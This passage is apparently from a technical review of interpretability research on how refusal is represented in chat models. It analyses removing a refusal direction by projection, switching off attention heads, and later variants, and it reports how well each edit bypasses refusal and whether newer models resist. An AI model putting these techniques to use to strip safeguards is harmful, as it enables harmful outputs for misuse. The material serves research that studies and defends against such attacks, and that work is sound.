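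| Needed to reverse it in the weights | r, and the row rᵀW for every matrix | The scaling factor, or a copy of the matrices |
| What must be true for it to work | One direction carries refusal | A few heads carry refusal |

Either edit is easy to turn on and off when it is applied while the model runs. When projection is applied to the weights, it erases the row rᵀW, which nobody can work out from the edited matrix. If a matrix was multiplied by a tiny number, dividing by that number restores it, apart from rounding errors, but a matrix of zeros can't be restored. Reversibility matters mainly to researchers, since anyone else can download the original model again.

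Zhou and colleagues store both of their operations in the weights. For flattening, they shrink the query or key matrix, which the head uses to score tokens. For zeroing, they shrink the value matrix, which forms part of M, and the head's output shrinks by the same factor. Averaging is harder to store because it needs a constant added back. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calculates a separate average for each token position, and a single bias vector cannot hold them all. Huang and colleagues' procedure cannot be stored as one set of edited weights either, because it chooses the heads again for each prompt.

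The last row of the table matters most for the evidence. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) lists a single refusal direction among the assumptions behind projection, and says that the original work left these assumptions unstated. Head ablation would work even if refusal used a dozen directions, as long as the same few heads wrote all of them.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 has 32 layers of 32 heads, so switching off 50 heads removes about 5 percent of the 1,024. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and r accounts for one of them, or 0.02 percent. These percentages count different things, but the two edits can be compared by how many output directions they remove. Each head works internally with 4,096/32 = 128 numbers, so its output can vary in at most 128 directions. Switching off 50 heads therefore removes up to 50 × 128 = 6,400 directions. Projection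 removes at most one from each of the 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, or 1,056 in total. By this count, switching off nine or more heads is a larger edit than projection. The count ignores how much each direction matters, so it is only a rough guide to the damage.

According to Zhou and colleagues, ablating one head changes only about 0.006 percent of the model's parameters. That figure is correct for the weights they rescale, but rescaling them disables everything the head normally does.

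### Two predictions

Head ablation should work only if a few heads carry most of the refusal signal. If the signal came equally from all 1,024 heads, removing 50 would take away about 5 percent of it. If much of it came from MLPs, removing heads wouldn't directly remove that part. In the example, switching off all three heads still leaves the MLP's 2.5 units. Measurements fall between these extremes. In the model that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined, 67 heads accounted for 80 percent of the heads' refusal-specific signal, and MLPs contributed 38 percent of the total. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out than those of attention.

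Switching off a head can reduce the signal by more than the head's own contribution, because MLPs depend on heads for information about earlier tokens. If head A supplies the information that the MLP responds to, switching it off may also remove the MLP's 2.5 units. The model may also stop refusing before the signal reaches zero. If the model in the example refused only when the total exceeded 6 units, removing head A would be enough.

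The second prediction is that ablating heads also removes whatever else those heads do. Most heads probably do several things. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) searched GPT-2 small for heads with a single task and found only 14 candidates, which suggests about 90 percent of its heads perform at least two. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that continues sequences (e.g. from "first" to "second") but also forms acronyms, copies earlier words and favours larger numbers over smaller ones.

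The damage to other abilities should therefore depend on which heads refusal uses. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five maths heads lowered general performance by only 1 percent. Removing five random heads lowered the maths score by 6 percent and changed the scores on seven other tests by less than 3 percent each. If refusal heads do little besides refusal, switching them off should do little other damage. If one of them also handles arithmetic, the model could abruptly lose that ability while everything else still works. Projection should disturb the model more mildly but more widely, because it slightly changes every component that writes to the residual stream.

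### Self-repair

Both predictions assume that the remaining components work as they did before the edit, but later components often compensate for part of what an edit removes. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate for a disabled attention layer. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recorded how much each later layer raised the original answer's score. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Some of this came from another attention layer, which raised the answer's score more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading word's score but lowered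 it less once the attention layer stopped raising it.

An opposing component can hide a head's importance. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of the word "sorry" and a later MLP responds by subtracting 7, leaving a net gain of 3. Switching off the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in one well-studied task in GPT-2 small to two heads that oppose others in this way.

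*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that when a single attention head is switched off, the rest of the model can partly compensate. This self-repair appeared in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Normalisation alone could restore roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, because removing the head's output can shrink the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up what remains. The study concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

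Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. In their account, the opposing components are already active in the intact model, and their contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

The constants "own" and γ are fixed for each component. A component with a negative γ acts as a counterweight, so its contribution rises as the original signal falls. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. If this is right, self-repair happens because the counterweights always oppose the signal and have less to oppose when it weakens, not because anything in the network reacts to damage. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the effect in this audit, well below the earlier estimate. However, the main evidence comes from a single true-or-false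 task, so other kinds of self-repair may exist.

Refusal itself also shows evidence of self-repair. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 110 features whose removal made the model comply with harmful requests, but 77 of these had been inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect, but leaving the inactive ones out of the edit reduced the number of prompts on which it worked from about 600 to 372, out of 861. They concluded that removing the active features switches on dormant ones, which then restore the refusal. This may still fit the account of Ahmad and colleagues, if the active features had been keeping the others just below their activation threshold.

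Self-repair should be a bigger problem for head ablation than for projection, because the remaining heads and MLPs can still write along r. Young suggests that self-repair could also help newer models resist projection, but does not measure this effect.

Self-repair also makes it harder to choose which heads to switch off. If two heads can replace each other, switching off either one has little effect, so testing heads one at a time would miss both. Zhou and colleagues therefore build a group step by step, adding the head that makes the most difference when the ones already chosen are off. This can still miss a pair of interchangeable heads, because neither makes much difference until the other is off.

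### Using the refusal direction to choose heads

Huang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use r to rank the heads, then switch off the entire output of those at the top. On each harmful prompt, a head's score is the size of its output along r at the last token:

score = |h · r| / (length of r)

In the example, head A scores 5, head B scores 2.2 and head C scores 0. r is not used after the ranking, so head A loses its third coordinate as it would under any other head ablation. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses a similar ranking for refusals that arise because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. In most cases, switching off the chosen heads reduced the component along the relevant direction more than switching off random heads, which served as a control.

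Huang and colleagues' score ignores the sign of a head's contribution. A head that adds −3 units along r works against refusal, but it would rank above head B, and switching it off would raise the total by 3. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found one such head among the ten that write most strongly along r in its model. The score also misses any head that writes nothing along r but supplies information to an MLP that does. Zhou and colleagues' search can find these heads because it measures how the model changes when a head is switched off.

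A further combination would show what else is lost when heads are switched off. Projecting r out of head A alone leaves a sum of (6.5, 1, 5), which has the same 4.7 units along r as switching the head off, but the third coordinate is still 5. If both edits removed refusal equally well on the same heads, any extra loss of ability from switching the heads off would have to come from removing the other things they write.

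## Experiments that remove the refusal direction

### The founding result

Arditi and colleagues tested whether projecting out r stops a model from refusing. They used 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

For each model, the researchers averaged the activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at each layer and for each formatting token that follows the request, which gave many candidate directions. Using another 32 requests of each kind, they chose the direction that best suppressed refusal when removed and best caused it when added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. The final tests used different requests.

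The removal test checks whether a model needs the direction to refuse. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. With r projected out, refusal rates fell sharply, and the models gave replies that the safety judge rated unsafe. The addition test checks whether the direction is enough to cause refusal. When the researchers added the whole difference in means at a single layer, the models began to refuse 100 harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

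Neither test would be convincing alone. Removing a direction could stop refusals because they depend on it, even if another signal determines whether the model refuses. Adding a direction could cause refusals even if it is only one of several separate triggers. A direction that passes both tests is a much better candidate for the signal that determines refusal, at least for the kinds of request tested.

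### Refusals that survive the edit

Arditi and colleagues also compared the edit with other ways of bypassing refusal, using 159 requests from another test set, HarmBench. The table shows the percentage of requests for which a classifier judged that the model produced the harmful content. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave.

| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
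|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models but protected the Llama-2 models considerably. Part of the gap seems to come from the wording, since Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the two families may also respond differently to system prompts in general.

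The last column matters most for misuse, because anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the system prompt. The middle column is more useful for understanding refusal. With its system prompt in place, Llama-2 7B failed to produce the harmful content for 77 percent of the requests, even though its residual stream contained nothing along r. Some of those failures may have been poor answers, but without the prompt the model produced the harmful content for 79.9 percent of the requests, which suggests that most of the failures were refusals and so the model must have had another way to refuse.

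Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied refusal on instruction in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. When the models were told to refuse every request, they refused harmless questions about physics, and removing the usual refusal direction did little to stop this. When the models were told to refuse only harmful requests, removing the direction still worked, unlike in Llama-2 with its safety guidelines.

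The researchers then tried to find the directions behind refusal when a model is instructed to refuse. They compared activations for refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions, and extracted up to five directions at once. Removing all five had little effect on refusal in Llama. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made the text incoherent.

This result may come from the method rather than from refusal on instruction being especially complex. Wang and colleagues measured these activations at the end of a finished reply, where a direction might represent that the text is a refusal instead of that the model is about to refuse. They also removed the directions in only part of the network, so later layers could have restored the signal. The experiment does show that a model can refuse without the signal that removal normally targets.

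### One direction or several

The claim that refusal has several directions can mean either that removing any one of several different directions suppresses refusal, or that removing a single direction is never enough. Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence for the first meaning as evidence for the second.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, provided the best-known evidence of the first kind. Instead of averaging activations, they trained directions to control refusal, and searched for whole regions in which every direction would work. They call such a region a concept cone. It contains every direction of the form

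r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are k directions at right angles to each other. The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

A threshold could explain why removing either of two arrows at right angles can switch off the same behaviour. Suppose a model refuses when its amounts along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 6, and a harmful request has 4 units along each. The total is 8, and removing either arrow lowers it to 4, so the model no longer refuses. This explanation is less plausible with more dimensions. If five arrows shared the signal equally, removing one would leave 80 percent of it, which would stop the refusal only if the original total was very close to the threshold. Arrows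 at right angles can also influence each other, because later layers take the output of earlier ones as input. Young reports that Wollschläger and colleagues intervened on such arrows and found that they were not necessarily independent.

A five-dimensional cone therefore contains many single directions to choose from, rather than five that must all be removed. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about refusals of harmful requests. In both of their models, one direction was nearly as effective as several, and different ways of calculating it gave distinct vectors with comparable effects.

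To test whether different kinds of refusal use different directions, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Some sets involved crime or hate speech. Others contained requests that were too vague, were beyond the model's abilities, or treated the model as a human being. One contained harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of the directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

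Yet adding almost any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the requests it should refuse, and 93 to 100 percent of those it should answer. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction from questions that treat the model as human produced refusals about not being human, and the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses, and differ in how they make it refuse.

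The steering strength weakens this conclusion. The researchers chose it so that the model would refuse at least 90 percent of harmful requests, and when a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions are hard to detect.

Removal gave very different results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests that each model no longer refused. The mixed direction is also a single vector, but the researchers calculated it using requests drawn from all 11 sets.

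| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Mixed | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A short calculation shows why addition and removal can disagree. Suppose there is one true refusal signal along a direction s, and the estimated arrow r has a cosine of c with it. Adding α units of r adds αc units along s, so a stronger push can make up for a poor estimate. Removing r from a signal along s leaves a share of

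1 − c²

and nothing can make up for that. With c = 0.5, doubling the push gives the full effect of adding s itself, but removal leaves 75 percent of the signal. With c = 0.9, removal leaves 19 percent.

Joad and colleagues' results could therefore come from 11 imperfect estimates of one signal. Mixing the requests would cancel what is peculiar to each set and leave what the sets share. When the researchers split the activations into features with sparse autoencoders, they found a small core of features that was active for refusals of all kinds and many others that appeared in only one or a few sets, which fits this explanation.

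It is unclear why the safety direction reversed at most 14 percent of refusals in the mixed test pool, when the same paper reports that removing it made refusals of harmful requests collapse. Arditi and colleagues had also suppressed refusal with a single direction in 13 models, including two of these three. Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from 32 requests of each kind, a quarter as many as Arditi and colleagues used, which may have made the estimates less accurate. Removing the safety direction also left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent on the sets that did not involve safety, so those refusals probably have components of their own.

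Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that refusal is a manifold, meaning a possibly curved region, instead of a single direction. They grouped the activations from harmful prompts with a self-organising map, which arranges similar vectors near each other on a grid, and subtracted the harmless average from the centre of each group to get several directions. With only one group, this would be the ordinary difference in means. Removing several of these directions together suppressed refusal better than removing one.

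The improvement is evidence that one average misses something, but what it misses may be part of a single refusal direction. Suppose refusal has only one direction, and two estimates of it each have a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction and unrelated errors. Removing one estimate leaves 36 percent of the signal, and removing both leaves 22 percent. Removing more directions also removes more information unrelated to refusal, and in Wang and colleagues' smaller model the text began to deteriorate when they removed three or more.

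Young also cites work on Llama-3-8B by Pan and colleagues, who found one dominant refusal direction and smaller ones, such as one for role-play, that modified its effect. This description best fits the evidence on harmful requests. A large part of the signal is common to all such requests, and many different directions overlap with it, while smaller parts depend on the kind of request.

### Choosing the requests to compare

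All these estimates depend on which harmless requests the researcher subtracts. If the harmful requests are about hacking and drugs while the harmless ones are about cooking and travel, the difference in means also contains a difference in topic. Researchers can match the topics, for instance by comparing requests to hack a network with requests to secure one. Petrov (2026) tried this in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, and it made the edit stop working.

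Petrov sorted 481 harmful requests into nine categories and wrote harmless requests to match each one. Before the edit, Qwen 3.5 2B refused all ten test requests. It refused none of them when Petrov edited any one of six layers using directions from 400 unmatched harmless requests, but it still refused at least nine when the directions came from the matched requests.

Petrov argues that matching cancels most of the difference, leaving a vector about a tenth as long, and that projecting out such a short vector barely changes the model. But the standard formula first rescales r to length 1, so the original length should not matter. If the edit skipped this step, its strength would depend on the square of the length, and a vector a tenth as long would make the edit a hundredth as strong. The failure would then be due to a faulty edit and would reveal little about refusal. The matched directions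 may instead have pointed the wrong way, because a small difference is harder to measure accurately. But they do not seem to have been far off. On 18 hand-made pairs of requests, one refused and one answered, they captured 60 percent of the difference, compared with 69 percent for the unmatched directions.

The experiment does not establish that the usual direction works only because it contains the topic, since it used one small model and ten test requests, and other researchers have found working directions using requests that differed less in topic. Yamaguchi and colleagues took all their requests from one collection of harmful and borderline requests, and compared those that a model consistently refused with those it consistently answered. Removing the resulting directions increased compliance with harmful requests.

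Another choice of requests can separate mistaken refusals from justified ones. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) compares ordinary harmless requests with pseudo-harmful ones, which only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The difference gives a false-refusal direction f. Removing f directly could also weaken refusals of harmful requests, because f overlaps with the true refusal direction r. The method therefore subtracts the overlap first:

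f' = f − r(rᵀf)

For example, if f = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6r from f leaves (0.64, −0.48). Rescaled to length 1, this is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r. Removing this direction reduces mistaken refusals without changing any activation's component along r at that point. This is evidence against a single mechanism controlling all refusals, since adjusting such a mechanism could not reduce only the mistaken ones. However, the method chooses its direction based on the first word of the reply, which is not a reliable sign of refusal.

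### Reasoning models

The models in the founding study began their answer immediately after the prompt. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which can be many paragraphs long, and the decision to refuse can come at any point in it. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four reasoning models. Three had learned to reason by imitating a larger model (distillation). The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, had learned by reinforcement learning, which included training to reason about safety rules.

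They first tested whether the chain of thought influences the decision. For each of 1,946 requests, they had the model write five chains of thought, then five final answers from each chain. If the decision were fixed before the reasoning began, answers from different chains would vary no more than answers from the same chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain were much more consistent than answers from different chains.

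In a distilled version of Llama 8B, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied or refused. Of two openings with almost the same meaning, one could lead consistently to compliance and the other consistently to refusal. The researchers had selected these requests because the outcome depended on the reasoning, so the result may not be typical. On similar requests, the outcome for GPT-OSS-20B became fixed more gradually.

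The researchers then removed a refusal direction estimated either from the tokens at the end of the prompt or from the whole chain of thought. They tested both versions on 24 requests that all four models had always refused. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. In the distilled Llama, the average score was 0.29 with the direction from the prompt and 0.89 with the one from the chain of thought. The other three models scored between 0.50 and 0.82 with either direction. Unfinished answers counted as 0, so the scores reflect damage to the model as well as refusal.

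Yamaguchi and colleagues call this edit less reliable on reasoning models than on ordinary chat models, and it also reduced the models' ability to reason. It may be less reliable because the chain of thought can preserve a decision in words. If a model writes that it must not help, the edit does not delete that sentence, and the model can attend to it when generating later tokens. The information could then influence the answer through directions other than r.

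### What the later variants change

Most later variants still assume a single refusal direction, as plain projection does, but try to do less damage. Others try to remove more of the refusal signal. The table follows Young's classification and adds Marshall and colleagues' affine edit.

| Variant | Assumption about refusal | What it tries to spare or capture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | One direction | Captures the difference in means |
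| Affine edit | One direction, with a normal value other than zero | Spares the usual amount along r |
| Projected abliteration | One direction, at right angles to average harmless activity | Spares what r shares with harmless activity |
| Magnitude-preserving abliteration | The same | Also spares the size of the weights |
| Self-organising maps | Several directions | Captures what one average misses |
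| Jacobian-space ablation | One direction, defined by its effect on later layers | Captures the part of the signal that the model uses |
| Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) | No particular direction | Captures any difference in what a matrix writes |

Projected abliteration uses the same correction as Dang and Ngo, who removed r's overlap with the average harmless activation. Magnitude-preserving abliteration also restores the row lengths that projection changes. But this multiplies the rows by different factors, which changes the output's direction, as unequal gains do in output normalisation. The edited matrix's output can then have a small component along r again. The variant accepts this incomplete removal in order to disturb the model less.

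This trade seems worthwhile. Young applied magnitude-preserving projection and plain projection to ten models, under the same limit on how far an edit could shift the model's next-word probabilities. The magnitude-preserving version left less refusal in all ten. In Qwen2.5-32B, the refusal rate was 3.9 percent with the magnitude-preserving version and 47.4 percent with plain projection. This is probably because an edit that disturbs harmless text less can be stronger before it reaches the limit.

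Young used the same ten models to compare removing one direction with removing several. Removing several, found with self-organising maps, left less refusal than plain projection in all ten models, as Piras and colleagues would expect. In seven of them, however, the magnitude-preserving edit left even less refusal, though it removes only one direction. Choosing better what to spare often mattered more than removing additional directions. The comparison is not entirely fair to Piras and colleagues, because Young used a modified version of their method with a narrower search for the best edit. But this version also restored the row lengths, which may account for part of its lead over plain projection.

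Jacobian-space ablation addresses the concern that a difference in means contains signals the model never uses for refusal. It selects a direction by calculating how that direction affects later layers and refusal words. Young could test it on only two small models, where refusal rates remained at 53 and 74 percent, the highest of any method on those models.

ARA, which Weidmann developed for Heretic, searches for a change to each matrix that preserves its output on harmless requests and moves its output on harmful requests towards the output on harmless ones. It does not estimate a refusal direction. The change can affect many more directions than the other edits can, so in principle it can remove a refusal signal of almost any shape, provided that the edited matrices write it. The change could also overfit to the requests used to find it and work less well on others.

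### Do newer models resist removal?

Weidmann reports that directional edits work well on older models but are often inadequate on the newest ones, where ARA does better. If this is true, developers may have made refusal harder to remove, perhaps unintentionally. Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart.

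Every model received the same edits with the same search effort. WildGuard, a judge model, then counted refusals on 972 harmful requests not used to choose the edits. The table shows how many percentage points higher the refusal rate was in the newer model of each pair. The third column is an average over three direction-based edits, or four for the last pair.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
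|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The model pairs show no general trend. The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's description, since the newer model kept far more refusal after directional edits but not after ARA. The large Qwen pair shows nearly the opposite, with the biggest increase after ARA. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused 18 points more than the older one before editing, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

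Many of these differences could also be due to chance. Heretic finds an edit by trying many versions, starting at random, so two searches on the same model can end with different edits. Young repeated all ten searches on the smallest pair with a new random start. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points, and in one case by 25.2. The 14.2-point increase after ARA in the table was 0.0 in the repeat.

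From these repeats, Young estimated that the result of a single search has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. A comparison between two models involves two searches, so its standard deviation is 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. If the two models were equally resistant, chance would still produce a gap of more than 13 points about a third of the time, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons for individual methods in the four larger pairs showed a gap of more than twice the standard deviation, or about 26 points.

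The result for directional edits in the OLMo pair is the best supported, partly because it averages three searches per model. Its 95 percent interval runs from 22 to 52 points. It was the only change in the table's last two columns that remained distinguishable from chance when Young assumed that random variation shrinks as refusal rates approach 0 or 100 percent. All these estimates depend on the assumption that searches on the larger models vary as much as those on the smallest pair, which Young did not test.

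An audit of a single pair could therefore be misleading, since testing only OLMo would suggest that newer models resist directional edits, while testing only Mistral would suggest that they do not. The choice of method can be just as misleading. Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3 percent of requests before editing, 90.1 percent after plain projection, and 0.6 percent after ARA.

The results also depend on the choice of requests. Young compiled 200 of the 972 requests himself, all asking for malicious code, and took the rest from public test sets. After directional edits, the newer Gemma refused 4.7 percentage points more requests overall than the older one. It refused 49.3 points more of the code requests but 6.8 points fewer of the public ones.

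The study also limited the effort put into each edit and how far it could change the model. Other people's published edits of two of the newer models left much less refusal. One edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent of the requests, compared with 14.0 percent for Young's best version. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the published edit refused 0.7 percent and Young's best version refused 10.8 percent. Resistance in this experiment therefore means that refusal survived a limited attempt to remove it, and a more determined person may succeed.

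The OLMo result could mean that refusal occupies more directions in the newer model. Young mentions earlier work in which training a small OLMo-2 model on refusals with more varied openings spread refusal across more directions and weakened single-direction edits. Young's results on Olmo-3.1-32B fit this explanation. The two single-direction edits left refusal rates of 65 and 68 percent, removing several directions left 42 percent, and ARA left 11 percent. But ARA also optimises for something different from the other edits, so its lower rate may not be due to its ability to change more directions. Young did not measure how many directions refusal occupies in either model.

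## Experiments that switch off attention heads

In 2023, the group that later found the refusal direction looked for the attention heads behind refusal in Llama-2 7B. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. They wrote 16 requests for instructions to make something harmful, and 16 that differed only in naming a harmless object, such as a pie. They then ran the model on a harmless request while inserting activations from a harmful one, and measured how much this raised the likelihood of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" as the first word of the reply.

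Most of the refusal signal at one formatting token came from attention, and six heads stood out. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs on a harmless request with their outputs on a harmful one, the model gave a weak refusal. When they doubled the copied outputs, it refused outright. Harmful requests shifted all six heads' outputs in a similar direction. Adding the average of these shifts to the residual stream caused refusals, and subtracting it could suppress them.

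This experiment shows that six heads can cause a refusal, but not that they are necessary, since other heads may carry the same signal. Researchers have to switch heads off to test whether they are necessary, and the studies that did this have conflicting results.

### A single head in Llama-2

Zhou and colleagues got the largest effect from the smallest edit. They flattened each head's attention in turn and measured how far the probabilities for the reply's first word moved, using KL divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. Llama-2 almost always begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so they assumed that a large shift meant a move towards compliance. However, a switch from one refusal phrase to another would also produce a large shift. For each request, they then flattened only the head that had caused the largest shift and let the model write up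 to 128 tokens.

Switching off one attention head raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered from 4 to 64 percent, averaged over three test sets. This is the 16-fold increase reported in the paper, and it is so large mainly because the starting rate was so low. In Vicuna 7B, another chat model built on the same base model, the rate only doubled, from 27 to 55 percent.

These figures also come from a plain question-and-answer format instead of Llama-2's official chat format. In the official format, the intact model answered none of the requests, so the increase can't be expressed as a multiple. Flattening one head raised the share answered to more than 30 percent, which is still a large effect.

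The 64 percent does not describe a single edited model, because the chosen head could differ from request to request. Zhou and colleagues therefore also looked for heads that matter across a whole test set. For each head, they measured how much the main directions of the last layer's activations on harmful requests changed when they flattened that head. Each cell in the table gives the increase in harmful answers in percentage points, first for the MaliciousInstruct test set and then for JailbreakBench.

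| Heads chosen | Operation | One head | Three heads | Five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole test set | Flattening | 63, 58 | 72, 68 | 66, 63 |
| Once for the whole test set | Zeroing | 1, −1 | 2, −1 | 3, 0 |
| Separately for each request | Flattening | 66, 62 | 33, 39 | 56, 52 |
| Separately for each request | Zeroing | 7, 3 | 32, 41 | 28, 44 |

One fixed head was about as effective as a head chosen for each request, so a permanent edit would also work. Zeroing can weaken refusal in Llama-2 if the right heads are zeroed. Zeroing a fixed set of heads did almost nothing, but zeroing three heads chosen for each request raised harmful answers by 32 and 41 points.

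The researchers flattened each of the 1,024 heads separately, and most made no noticeable difference. The few that did were the same in both test sets, and one early head mattered far more than the rest. That head affects more than the first word of the reply. When the researchers started the reply with compliant words, the intact model still often changed course and refused. It gave harmful answers to 35 to 47 percent of requests, compared with 68 to 76 percent when the head was flattened.

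Zhou and colleagues interpret such heads as extracting the harmful content of a request, but the heads may have a more general function. When the researchers replaced all the attention weights in the chat model with those of the base model, which had received no refusal training, the combined model still refused nearly as well. The heads must therefore have learned most of what they do before refusal training. Refusal training probably changed other components to respond to the heads' output.

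In another test, the researchers gave the model with the flattened head a long system prompt full of safety instructions. In the examples they print, the model repeated parts of the system prompt instead of refusing or answering. If flattening had removed only refusals, the model should have answered. Flattening may also make it harder for the model to distinguish the request from the text around it, which could explain the repetition.

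The scoring adds some uncertainty to the rate of harmful replies. Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases, after setting aside very short or repetitive replies. Fluent text on the wrong subject would therefore count as harmful. But the list includes ordinary words such as "However" and "responsible", so some real answers would count as refusals. These errors push the rate in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is larger.

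### Removing dozens of heads

Huang and colleagues ranked attention heads by their output along the refusal direction r, then tested the ranking on 50 harmful requests in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2 7B. For each request, they zeroed up to 200 of the top-ranked heads and used the judge model Llama Guard 3 to rate the reply. Zeroing even a moderate number of heads substantially raised the share of harmful replies. With 50 heads off, Llama-3 gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused.

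The main results compare the edited models with intact ones, not with models missing 50 random heads, so losing any 50 heads might have the same effect. There is some indirect evidence against this. After further training with random heads switched off, the models' harmful replies increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. If losing any 50 heads broke refusal, the retrained models should have failed just as quickly. However, the extra training included refusals, so it may also have strengthened refusal in general.

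In Llama-2, several heads ranked in the top 50 for every request. They were mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas the heads Zhou and colleagues found most important were mainly in early layers. Both findings could be right, because ranking heads by their output along r misses those that contribute only by supplying information to later components.

Removing more heads did not always produce more harmful answers. As more heads were switched off, Qwen more often began its replies with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by". It did this in none of its replies with 50 heads off, 4 percent with 100, 36 percent with 150 and 46 percent with 200. A phrase list could count such a reply as a refusal and a safety judge would rate it safe, but Huang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of confusion. With around 200 heads off, output became too short or incoherent to assess.

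In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used an optimisation algorithm to choose which components to switch off. They gave each component of Llama-3.1 8B an on-off switch, then trained the switches on 100 examples to make the model answer harmful requests with as little switched off as possible. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on requests like those used in training and on a separate test set, AgentHarm.

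| Switched off | Similar requests | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9 | 81.5 |

The model has 1,024 heads, so 8.89 percent is 91 of them. Removing these produced nearly the same rate of harmful answers on both test sets, so the switches probably had not just adapted to the training requests. But about 40 percent of requests still got no harmful answer, and the edit reduced general knowledge more than the edits that included neurons.

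Switching off neurons worked much better, which suggests that whole heads are a poor unit for removing refusal. It does not prove that refusal is mainly in the MLPs, because Yu and colleagues define a neuron as any single output of a weight matrix, which can include parts of attention. The heads that training switches off also may not be the ones that normally produce refusals. With so many combinations to choose from, training could select heads whose absence makes the model more likely to comply for some other reason.

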